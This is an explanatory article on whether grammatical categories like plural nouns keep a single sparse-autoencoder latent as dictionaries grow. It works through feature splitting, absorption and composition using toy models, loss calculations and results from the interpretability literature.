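# Do grammatical categories survive as single features when sparse autoencoder dictionaries grow?

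## What would it mean for a sparse autoencoder to have a feature for plural nouns?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a short list of active units, drawn from a dictionary that may hold thousands or millions of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, use SAEs because the units often match something a person can name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Grammar is a good test of how far that match goes, because linguists have labelled large bodies of text by hand and a language model must represent number in some form to write "the dogs are" and not "the dogs is". Anyone with labelled text can check whether a dictionary has one unit for plural nouns, a separate unit for each common plural, or a general unit that unexpectedly misses some plurals.

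### From activations to latents

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are whole common words or fragments of rare ones. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The numbers that represent a token at a given point in this process are called its activation.

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied number agreement in Pythia-70m, a very small open model. They stress that the tokenizer is not designed to split off grammatical endings. "Child" and "children" are separate entries in the vocabulary, and nothing in the input marks one as the plural of the other, so if the model treats plurals as a class, it learned to do so.

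A single neuron, which is one position in the vector, rarely corresponds to such a class. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which each feature is a direction across many neurons and the directions overlap slightly, so the model can represent more features than it has neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes this as a hypothesis, since neurons can respond to several things for other reasons.

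An SAE is a way of searching for those directions. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of $m$ non-negative numbers, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The $W$ and $b$ terms are learned weights and offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of the entries to zero. Each of the $m$ units is a latent. It has an activation $f_i(x)$ on every token, usually zero, and a decoder direction $d_i$, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. A feature is a property that the language model represents, such as "plural", whether or not any latent matches it. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both. In the terms used here, an SAE has a feature for plural nouns if one of its latents matches that feature of the model.

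Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes using many latents. Ideally it would penalize L0, the number of latents active on a token (reported as an average over tokens). But L0 is a count, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. Early SAEs instead used the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' activations. An SAE could lower this penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking every latent's activation and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. Designers prevent this by fixing each decoder direction at length one. Even then, the penalty also reduces the activations of latents that should be strongly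 active.

Later designs control the number of active latents more directly. The TopK SAEs of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) keep the $k$ largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead keep the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so the average is $k$ per token but a token can have more or fewer. In their tests, some tokens had one active latent and others had more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent.

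Dictionary size, or width, is the number $m$. Bricken and colleagues went from 512 latents to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reached 16 million. L0 has grown far less; Bussmann and colleagues set $k$ at 16, 32 or 64. So a few dozen latents must account for everything the model represents about "dogs" in its sentence, including the word itself, the topic and the grammar, even as the number of available latents keeps growing.

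### The categories and the words that blur them

The question concerns three kinds of grammatical category: part of speech, number (singular or plural) and tense (past or present). Part of speech is the broadest. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) uses the 17 Universal Dependencies tags, a standard set of labels for annotating text in many languages. The tags include open classes, such as nouns and verbs, which regularly gain new words, and closed classes, such as determiners and conjunctions, which have a small, fixed membership. Number and tense are finer categories, since plural nouns are a subset of nouns and past-tense verbs are a subset of verbs.

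Some words' spelling nearly determines their grammatical category. "Children" is always a plural noun, and "dogs" almost always is, though it can be a verb, as in "bad luck dogs him". A latent could classify these words correctly by activating on a fixed list of tokens. The category of other words depends on context. "Drink" is a verb in "to drink" and a noun in "the drink". "Walked" is a past tense in "she walked" and a participle in "she had walked". "Sheep" is singular after "one" and plural after "three". These words matter more than their frequency suggests, because they distinguish a latent for a grammatical category from a latent for a set of spellings.

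Nouns like "sheep", which have the same form in the singular and plural, are difficult to use as tests because the models in question process text from left to right. The activation at a token holds information only from that token and the ones before it. In "three sheep", the cue to number comes before the noun, but in "the sheep were grazing" it comes one word after. A latent that stays off at "sheep" in the second example has therefore not failed to reflect any information available at that token, yet a human annotator who has seen the whole sentence will still mark the word plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov ran into the same difficulty with "the city houses", where "houses" may be a verb or a plural noun. They kept only words that an automatic parser had tagged as nouns, or as verbs, in more than 75% of their uses. This makes the measurements cleaner but excludes many of the words that would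 test abstraction hardest.

### When a category has its own latent

Suppose someone picks out a latent and proposes that it stands for plural nouns. Two fractions test the proposal:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{plural nouns on which it fires}}{\text{all tokens on which it fires}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{plural nouns on which it fires}}{\text{all plural nouns}}$$

If a text contains 1,000 plural nouns and the latent fires on 700 tokens, of which 630 are plural nouns, the latent's precision is 0.90 and its recall is 0.63. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is 0.74. Bricken and colleagues call precision "specificity" and recall "sensitivity".

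Both numbers depend on choices that have little to do with grammar, such as how strong an activation must be to count as firing. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script, and 81% of the tokens on which it was active were in that script. The share was 25% among its weakest activations and 98% among activations above 5. The SAE's sparsity also matters. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that latents for the first letter of a word tend to be precise but have poor recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. A single SAE is therefore weak evidence about a category.

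Generality is a third requirement, since a latent can score well on both fractions without it. A few very common words may make up a large share of the plural nouns in a text, so a latent that covers only those could still have fairly high recall. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a latent that seemed to mark plural nouns until they tried more sentences and saw that it marked plural nouns for humans, such as "children". Sentences about people alone would not have revealed this. A convincing test therefore scores each word separately and includes words and sentence types that were not used to choose the latent.

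### Four outcomes on the same four words

In each of the sentences "Two dogs barked", "The children laughed", "Many years passed" and "Three sheep grazed", the model has enough information to identify the noun as plural by the time it reaches it. The table shows, in idealised form, which latent adds the plural direction to the reconstruction. Other latents, such as those for topic or position, would also be active.

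| Outcome | dogs | children | years | sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | plural noun | plural noun | plural noun | plural noun |
| Splitting | the word "dogs" | the word "children" | the word "years" | "sheep" as a plural |
| Absorption | plural noun | the word "children" | plural noun | plural noun |
| Composition | plural animal | plural person | plural unit of time | plural animal |

All four can reconstruct the activations equally well, so the reconstruction loss does not favour survival. The sparsity term often works against it, because one specific latent can represent what would otherwise require both a specific latent and a general one.

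Survival is the case in which the general latent stays active on every member, whatever word-specific latents fire beside it.

In feature splitting, several more specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent of a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues first described it after watching a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, become three and then many more as the dictionary grew. The general direction remains as part of the specific latents. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) give the example of punctuation in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. A latent for commas includes the "punctuation mark" direction in its own decoder direction, and so do the latents for periods and question marks, but the dictionary no longer has a single latent for punctuation. Their remedy is to make the first latents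 reconstruct the activation without the later ones. Splitting can be harmless. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words that begin with a capital L and another for lowercase l, and a researcher could easily use the pair together, but a category spread over thousands of nouns would be harder to use.

In absorption, the general latent remains but stops firing on some of the tokens it should cover. This requires a child feature that never occurs without its parent, as "the word children" never occurs without "plural noun". The child's latent takes over the parent's direction, and the parent's latent stops firing wherever the child occurs. Chanin and colleagues found an example in a Gemma Scope SAE. One latent detects words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short", an exception that nothing in the word's spelling would predict. A latent for the word "short"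 fires instead. Its decoder direction is only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes roughly the same amount of that direction.

Composition merges independent features into one latent. The standard example is a dictionary that has a latent for "red triangle" but none for "red" or "triangle". Being an animal and being plural are independent in this sense, since a noun can have either property without the other, as "dog" and "years" do. On plural nouns alone, composition looks the same as splitting into groups by meaning, so distinguishing them requires singular nouns. If "one dog" and "one sheep" activate a "singular animal" latent, and no latent covers both singular and plural animals, the dictionary has merged two features.

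In grammar, it is still hard to separate child latents from compound ones. A latent for "dogs" can be described equally well as a child of "plural noun" or as a compound of "dog" and "plural". The second description is better if the model has a feature for the noun "dog" that the singular and the plural share.

### What the top examples would show

People usually judge a latent by its top examples, the dozen or so passages on which it fires most strongly. For a surviving plural latent, these would contain a variety of plural nouns, and the reader would label it correctly. The list would look the same for a latent that had lost "children" to absorption, because a dozen examples leave out thousands of plural nouns anyway and the reader wouldn't notice that "children" was one of them.

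The examples for a split latent would repeat the word "dogs". The label "the word dogs" would be correct, but we still wouldn't know whether the dictionary also has a general plural latent. If a latent instead combines "plural" with "animal", a reader who sees dogs, sheep, horses and cows may well label it "animals" without noticing that every example is plural.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent that looks interpretable from its activating examples fails to fire on similar text. They gave a language model the passages that activate a latent, asked it for similar ones, and checked whether the latent fired on them. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, they examined 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23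 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who did not know where each passage came from, rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of the real examples held back as a control.

By this measure, about 6% of the latents that looked clean had serious gaps. However, the measure is lenient for the present purpose because it compares a latent with its own examples. A latent for "dogs" that fires on every "dogs" would get a perfect score, though its recall for plural nouns is close to zero. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate latents against an established inventory of categories, not on top examples alone. For plural nouns, that means running the SAE over a labelled corpus and counting every token, including those on which the latent didn't fire.

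## Why would training replace a general category with word-specific features?

Replacing a general category with word-specific features lowers the loss. If the latent for a word also carries the plural direction, the general latent can stay off, and the sparsity penalty is smaller for the same reconstruction.

### The cost of "dogs"

Suppose the model's activation at "dogs" is $p + d$, where $p$ is the direction for plural nouns, $d$ is the direction for what is specific to "dogs", and the two are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation at "cats" is then $p + c$, and so on for every other plural noun.

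In a dictionary with separate latents, one latent has the decoder direction $p$ and the other has $d$, and both fire at strength 1. In a dictionary with a merged latent, the latent for "dogs" has the decoder direction $(p + d)/\sqrt{2}$, where the division keeps its length at 1. It fires at strength $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, and reproduces $p + d$ alone.

| Dictionary | Latents that fire on "dogs" | L0 | L1 | Reconstruction error |
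|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | plural noun (1), the word "dogs" (1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Merged | the word "dogs" (1.41) | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The saving depends on the general latent staying off on "dogs", since otherwise the reconstruction would contain $p$ twice. Encoder weights of $p - d$ can keep it off, because they give $1 - 1 = 0$ on "dogs" and 1 on "cats". The latent's decoder direction is still exactly $p$, so anyone who inspects only the decoder will see a plural direction and no sign that the latent doesn't activate on "dogs".

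TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but their training also favors merging latents. Only $k$ latents can be active on a token, so merging two of them makes room for another, which can reduce some of the remaining reconstruction error.

Till (2024) made an early version of this argument in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, several months before the absorption paper. Till wanted to explain why Bricken and colleagues had found hundreds of latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical prose and physics writing. Each latent could be a combination of two simpler features, the word and the subject matter. Once these combinations cover every context in which "the" appears, the dictionary no longer needs a latent for "the" itself. A follow-up the next month, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the idea on artificial data and found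 that the autoencoders did learn such combinations.

### A toy model with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on synthetic data with features they had defined. The four features were perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 fired on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%, always at strength 1. Each input was the sum of its active features. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of these inputs, using an L1 penalty.

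When the four features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them, with one latent each. The researchers then made feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, while keeping its overall rate at 5% of inputs. If feature 0 is "plural noun" and feature 1 is "the word dogs", this is like a language in which one in five plural nouns is "dogs".

The SAE now showed absorption. The latent for feature 0 kept the correct decoder direction but stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 became a mixture of both features' directions. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features as cleanly as before. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (2024), a blog post on the same experiments, lists some of the activations. On an input containing both features, only one latent fires, at 1.42, almost exactly the $\sqrt{2}$ calculated above.

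Real features are less regular, and some variations of the experiment bear on grammar. In one, the strength of feature 0 varied from input to input, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A merged latent adds its two directions in a fixed ratio, so it can't match these changes. The general latent compensated by firing weakly, at 0.20 when feature 0 had strength 1.0 and at 0.10 when it had strength 0.9. At 0.75 it didn't fire. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. A researcher who counts any activation above zero as firing would record some of these cases as hits and others as misses, although the underlying situation is the same.

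In another variation, the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, much as "dogs" is occasionally a verb. The general latent then fired at 0.61 on inputs with both features, compared with 1.00 on inputs with only the parent (feature 0). With the L1 penalty quadrupled, it did not fire at all on inputs with both. So the general latent can stop firing on these inputs even if the child sometimes occurs without its parent, but how often such exceptions can occur depends on the penalty.

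Chanin and colleagues also trained a BatchTopK SAE on twelve features, with $k = 2$, and absorption appeared there too. Tying the encoder and decoder to the same directions removed it, because a latent can no longer read $p - d$ while writing $p$. But when the researchers packed ten features into nine dimensions, so that the directions had to overlap, the tied SAE no longer reconstructed its inputs exactly. The post reports no test of tied weights on a real language model.

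### The formal argument

The paper also contains a proof that absorption lowers the loss. It describes a range of SAEs with a single number $\delta$, from no absorption at $\delta = 0$ to full absorption at $\delta = 1$. In the notation used here, the general latent has encoder $p - \delta d$ and decoder $p$, and the word's latent has encoder $d$ and decoder $d + \delta p$. On "dogs" the general latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the word's latent at 1, so the reconstruction is

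$$(1-\delta)\,p + (d + \delta p) = p + d$$

for every value of $\delta$. The reconstruction error is always zero, which leaves only the L1 term. If a share $q_{\text{dogs}}$ of all tokens are "dogs" and a share $q_{\text{other}}$ are other plural nouns, the average L1 cost of the two latents is

$$q_{\text{dogs}}\,(2-\delta) + q_{\text{other}}.$$

This falls as $\delta$ rises, at a rate equal to the frequency of "dogs", so it is lowest at full absorption for any word that occurs.

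The proof lets the decoder direction of the word's latent grow from length 1 to length $\sqrt{2}$, whereas SAEs with an L1 penalty normally hold it at 1. The result still holds with the length fixed at 1, because the L1 penalty on "dogs" is then $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which keeps falling as $\delta$ rises, from 2 to 1.41. A more serious limit is that the proof compares only SAEs within this one range. It shows that absorption does better than keeping the two latents separate, but a quite different arrangement might do better than both.

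Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) explain absorption differently in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their main loss includes only reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty, and the activation function keeps latents off. They prove that hierarchies among features lead to absorption patterns that are partial minima of training. At a partial minimum, no small change to the encoder alone lowers the loss, and no change to the decoder alone does either. Their simplest example of training getting stuck this way has two features and two latents. One latent fires on both features and the other never fires. Both gradients are zero, even though the error is 1 and an error of 0 is possible.

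If they are right, a better penalty may not be enough, because an SAE that reaches an absorbed arrangement early in training could stay there even when a better one exists. However, the analysis approximates features as so sparse that they mostly occur one at a time, which fits poorly with a parent feature that occurs alongside every one of its children.

### How dictionary size comes in

Chanin and colleagues' proof assumes that the dictionary has a latent for "dogs", but a small dictionary may not have one. In that case the general latent fires on "dogs" and reconstructs $p$ but not $d$, so the squared error is 1 on every occurrence of the word. Adding a merged latent for "dogs" removes this error and leaves L0 at 1, since the new latent fires in place of the general one. The total benefit is proportional to how often the word occurs, so the most common words should get their own latents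 first.

A small example shows how quickly this affects the general latent. Suppose a language has ten plural nouns whose frequencies fall as 1/rank, so the second is half as common as the first and the third is a third as common. Suppose also that every noun with its own latent is fully absorbed.

| Nouns with their own latent | Nouns left to the general latent | Share of plural tokens on which it fires |
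|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 1 | 9 | 66% |
| 2 | 8 | 49% |
| 3 | 7 | 37% |
| 5 | 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

With three word-specific latents, the general latent still covers seven of the ten nouns but only 37% of the plural tokens, so it looks more intact to a researcher who counts words than to one who counts tokens. Its precision stays perfect because it fires only on plural nouns. In the last row it never fires, and the category has split completely. In this example, then, absorption is a stage between survival and splitting.

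A realistic vocabulary has a much longer tail of rare words. With 1,000 plural nouns under the same rule, the general latent is left with 31% of plural tokens when the 100 most common nouns have their own latents, and 9% when the 500 most common do. It therefore shrinks gradually before it disappears. Chanin and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in real models, where absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

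Latents for words also compete with latents for everything else, and Till argues that a larger dictionary need not use its extra latents for features it lacks. If two common features occur together in varying proportions, several latents for different mixtures of them can lower the loss more than a first latent for something rare. A dictionary could therefore grow a great deal and still have no latent for some rare plural.

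### Dog, dogs and the problem with trees

"Dogs" shares its noun with "dog" and its plural number with "cats", so it may be a compound of two independent features, the noun and the plural, rather than a child of "plural noun", as we have treated it so far.

*Looking for feature absorption automatically*, a blog post on detecting absorption, works out what sparsity favours in this case. Call the two features $A$ and $B$, again perpendicular and of length 1. Three latents can reconstruct every combination with only one of them active at a time:

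| Latent | Encoder | Bias | Writes | With $A$ = the noun "dog" and $B$ = plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ without $B$ | $A - B$ | 0 | $A$ | singular "dog" |
| $B$ without $A$ | $B - A$ | 0 | $B$ | plurals other than "dogs" |
| both | $A + B$ | −1 | $A + B$ | "dogs" |

When both features are present, the first two encoders give 0 and the third gives $2 - 1 = 1$. When only $A$ is present, the first gives 1 and the others give 0. The plural latent still has a gap at "dogs", and now the noun latent has one too, because it fires on "dog" but not on "dogs". A noun latent that doesn't fire on the plural form would be a sign that the dictionary has formed compounds. The post describes an automatic search for absorption based on this algebra, but the search didn't work in practice.

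Compounds use up dictionary space. Representing 1,000 nouns with one latent per noun and a shared plural latent would take 1,001 latents, two of which would fire on each plural. Giving every singular and plural form its own compound would take 2,000, but only one would fire on each word. A verb such as "take" has five forms, so 1,000 such verbs would need about 5,000 compounds. Only a large dictionary has room for this many, which is a second reason to expect general grammatical latents to weaken as width grows.

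Evidence suggests that real absorption looks more like overlapping categories than a tree of nested ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, examined 7,067 latents that had absorbed part of a first-letter feature, in 31 SAEs. Each of them fired on some tokens where the general latent did not. This partly follows from the definition, since an absorbing latent has to fire where the general one does not. The more informative result is that about half of the tokens on which these latents fired did not begin with the letter.

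In one SAE, the latent for words starting with S missed 682 test tokens, and a single other latent accounted for 306 of them. That latent fired on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens began with S. Other absorbing latents covered a word and its translations, such as "love", "Liebe" and "amor". These latents are defined by meaning and absorb a letter only incidentally. A latent for "dog" in all its forms could absorb part of a grammatical feature in the same way.

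In the same study, the researchers looked for compound latents, which are single latents that match the overlap of two properties, such as starting with a given letter and following a space. At most 0.3% of cases reached an F1 above 0.7. This is weak evidence about number or tense, because the properties concerned spelling and were tested on isolated tokens. Still, the SAEs mostly did not learn a latent for each overlap, even though doing so would have saved an activation. The pressure to save activations therefore doesn't guarantee that training will produce compound latents in every case.

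### Predictions for grammar

In a discussion under the online announcement of the absorption paper, one participant expected absorption wherever a frequently firing feature occurs together with rarer ones. The participant's example was a "noun" latent, which would probably stop firing on words such as "dogs" and "cats", though someone would need to check this experimentally. A commenter on *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* similarly says that a model certainly represents nouns and verbs, but that latents for them would fire very often, which a sparsity penalty discourages.

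The cost argument allows more specific predictions. These are inferences from it, and none of them is a finding:

- Frequent, unambiguous forms should leave the general latent first. "Children" and "years" are better candidates than "dogs", and all three are better than a plural that appears once in a million words.
- Rare plurals should stay with the general latent, since a limited dictionary has no latent for them. A general plural latent in a very wide SAE may therefore look like a latent for uncommon plural nouns.
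- Closed classes should split completely before open ones do. There are few determiners and most are common, so a dictionary can soon have a latent for each. Nouns have a long tail that keeps a general latent in use.
- Ambiguous forms, such as "drinks" and "sheep", should stay with the general latent longer than their frequency suggests.

The last prediction needs some arithmetic. Suppose "drinks" is a plural noun in a share $r$ of its uses and a verb in the rest, and the loss charges $\lambda$ for each active latent. With separate latents the word costs $\lambda(1 + r)$ on average, because the plural latent fires only when needed. A single merged latent always costs $\lambda$, but on the verb uses it adds some plural direction that should not be there and too little of the word's own, for a squared error of about 1/2. The average total is then $\lambda + (1-r)/2$, which is lower only if

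$$r > \frac{1}{1 + 2\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$, a form would have to be a plural noun in more than 83% of its uses before merging lowered the loss. This protects ambiguous forms from merging only while the dictionary is small, because a larger one can have separate latents for "drinks" as a noun and "drinks" as a verb, each of which is unambiguous.

A general latent can miss a word for reasons unrelated to absorption, so the predictions have to be tested with care. Zhang, Lin and colleagues give the example of Indonesian verbs with the prefix *ber-*. A probe correctly identified the first letter of 84 such verbs that the general latent missed, but only one of these misses was a case of absorption. The model encoded the first letter of these words weakly, so the latent had little to respond to. The model may also encode number weakly in rare or ambiguous plurals. If a plural latent misses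 a rare noun, the researcher has to check whether another latent supplies the plural direction before attributing the miss to absorption.

### When the general latent wins

In the calculations so far, training favours specific latents whenever the dictionary has room for them. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition under which training favours the general latent instead. The paper uses "absorption" for the case where one parent direction replaces the children, the reverse of Chanin and colleagues' usage. An appendix notes the difference and separates three meanings of the word.

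In their model, a parent direction $v$ has several children, each of the form $v + \alpha r_i$. The $r_i$ are the parts particular to each child, at right angles to $v$ and to one another, and $\alpha$ sets how large those parts are. Suppose $k$ children are active at once. A dictionary of children uses $k$ latents and makes no error, so its cost is $\lambda k$. A dictionary with only the parent uses one latent and loses all the particular parts, so its cost is $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is at least as cheap when

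$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.33 for four, and it approaches 0.25 as $k$ grows. The parent is more advantageous when more children are active together, because one latent can then replace many.

For a grammatical category, however, $k$ is usually 1, because a token such as "dogs" is only one plural noun. With one active child, the children's dictionary has a loss of $\lambda$ and the parent's has a loss of $\lambda + \alpha^2$, so the parent-only code never has the lower loss, however high the penalty. Keeping both the parent and a separate latent for the particular part gives a loss of $2\lambda$, which is also more than $\lambda$. The formula therefore implies that the penalty can't preserve a general plural latent, though *HiPACE* does not draw this conclusion for grammar. A dictionary too small to hold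 every word can preserve it, but small dictionaries also cause hedging, in which a latent mixes in parts of correlated features that have no latent.

Some tests of the threshold are stronger than others. On artificial data, the predicted transition was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 settings, but this test computed each strategy's loss on each sample and recorded which was lower, so it mostly confirms the algebra. A harder test trained actual TopK SAEs on artificial data, and the observed transition was within one step of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

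The first test on a real model failed. The researchers used Pythia-160m and 50 families of nouns from WordNet, a database that groups words under more general ones, such as "apple" and "pear" under "fruit". Their preregistered measure was how often the members of a family share the same strongest latent. They expected it to have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with the threshold, but found +0.41. They traced much of this to differences in family size and developed a second measure, which compares how well the dictionary's decoder directions match the family as a whole with how well they match its individual members. This measure gave correlations of −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. On new families, with the method fixed beforehand, the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91, and randomly assembled families did not reproduce the effect.

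The second result is evidence that these dictionaries reflect the structure of word families. It is weaker evidence for the threshold, which concerns the number of children active at once, because ordinary text does not isolate that number. Adding the parent direction to the model's activations also had the same median effect on its output as adding a child direction, so the experiment did not single out a separate parent latent. In addition, the families group words by meaning, so their members can plausibly be active together, as in a passage about fruit.

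*HiPACE* also considers Matryoshka training, in which the first few latents must reconstruct the activation without the later ones. It argues that if the first latent aligns with the parent, the parent is kept, and the only remaining choice is whether to add what is specific to each child. Adding it is worthwhile when $\lambda < \alpha^2$, regardless of $k$. The argument assumes this alignment rather than deriving it, but it describes how a general latent could survive at $k = 1$ in a dictionary with room for every word.

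## What happens to broad features in general as dictionaries grow?

Most evidence on growing dictionaries comes from features that have little to do with grammar, such as data encodings, chemical elements, girls' names and the first letters of words. Broad latents usually become narrower as the dictionary grows, but some stay recognisable through much of that growth while failing to fire on individual members of their category. Researchers have counted these failures across many SAEs mainly for first letters, and their method needs several changes to work on plurals or past tenses.

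### Splitting in the early dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on a one-layer language model. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, while the SAE with 4,096 had three that together covered about the same tokens. One responded more to letters, another to digits, and the third to base64 strings that encode readable text. The third latent's pattern was unclear until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces.

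The larger dictionary separates letters from digits, which the smaller one did not, and this distinction is one the language model uses. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a token that is a single digit shouldn't be followed by another digit. Accordingly, the digit latent supports digits as the next token much less than the letter latent does.

Latents for "the" split by subject matter as dictionaries grow. In the 512-latent dictionary, one latent fires partway through noun phrases in mathematical prose, most strongly on "the" but also on "this" and on adjectives such as "special". It makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. The 16,384-latent dictionary has a similar latent for machine-learning writing, which makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and another for abstract algebra, which does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". The larger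 dictionaries also separate "the" from "a", and one of them has more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the".

The latent in the small dictionary was partly grammatical, since it covered several kinds of word that come before a noun. Its successors are tied more closely to an article and a topic. The larger dictionaries could still have a general latent for determiners that fires alongside a hundred latents for "the", but the change shows how many latents a single very common word can take up.

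Between one dictionary size and the next, some latents split and others merged, so they did not form a neat tree. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would recover some ideal set of features, and that a small dictionary is a summary of that set. If so, features should eventually stop splitting as dictionaries grow.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tests this on small networks whose task limits how many meaningful features there can be. The networks have 64 hidden neurons and compute whether groups of four bits contain an odd number of ones. The dictionaries have between half and 16 times as many latents as the networks have hidden neurons. With an L1 penalty of 0.1 or more, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew, though a penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely. With a penalty of 0.01, the number kept rising at every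 size tested. A rising count can therefore come from the SAE's settings rather than from further structure in the network. Nobody knows the right number of features for a real language model, so we can't tell from the count alone when useful splitting has ended.

### New features and finer copies of old ones

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. A San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart among the nearby latents of the smallest, so some of the extra latents represented things the smallest dictionary had missed.

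As dictionaries grow, common concepts tend to get their own latents before rare ones, as a test on chemical elements showed. The researchers gave the model the name of an element, took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had a language model describe each one. A human rater then judged whether any description singled out that element. Elements that appear often in the training text almost always had a latent, and rare ones did not. The same held for cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group.

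A concept becomes more likely than not to have a latent when its frequency reaches slightly less than one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that ever fire. (The largest dictionary had only about 12 million of these.) If this rule carries over to grammar, a plural that makes up one token in 20,000 would get its own latent in a dictionary with roughly 20,000 live latents, and a plural that makes up one in a million would need about a million. Gemma Scope's dictionaries, which have from about 16,000 to a million latents, would therefore cover the range in which ordinary plurals, from the common to the fairly rare, get their own latents.

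In the element study, Templeton and colleagues looked for latents for specific elements, but did not check whether a latent for chemical elements in general stopped firing on some of them as the specific latents appeared. Elsewhere in the paper they score how precise their latents are, but a general latent that missed some elements would still pass that test. They report more difficulty in measuring how reliably a latent fires on everything it should.

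A missing latent is also only weak evidence that information is missing. The largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. Several broader latents can also identify something specific together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used a method they call stitching to separate new latents from finer copies of existing ones. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its latents, so a researcher can add a latent from a large dictionary to a small one and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies something the small dictionary lacked, but if it rises, the latent duplicates what is already there, and the researcher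 can instead use it to replace the similar latents in the small dictionary.

Testing every combination would take too long, so for each latent in the larger dictionary, they found the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one, measured by cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). In GPT-2 Small, latents with a best match below 0.7 tended to lower the error, so they classed these as new.

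By this test, 657 (43%) of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary were new compared with a dictionary of 768. Adding the latents below the threshold to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. One of the new latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest match in the smaller dictionary has a similarity of only about 0.3. Some mismatch occurs even between dictionaries of the same size, but less of it. In one such pair, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7.

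The remaining latents resembled old ones but represented the same information with fewer latents active at once. Some resembled several old latents, so the larger dictionaries had combined features as well as split them. Leask and colleagues then used meta-SAEs to break one SAE's decoder directions into simpler parts.

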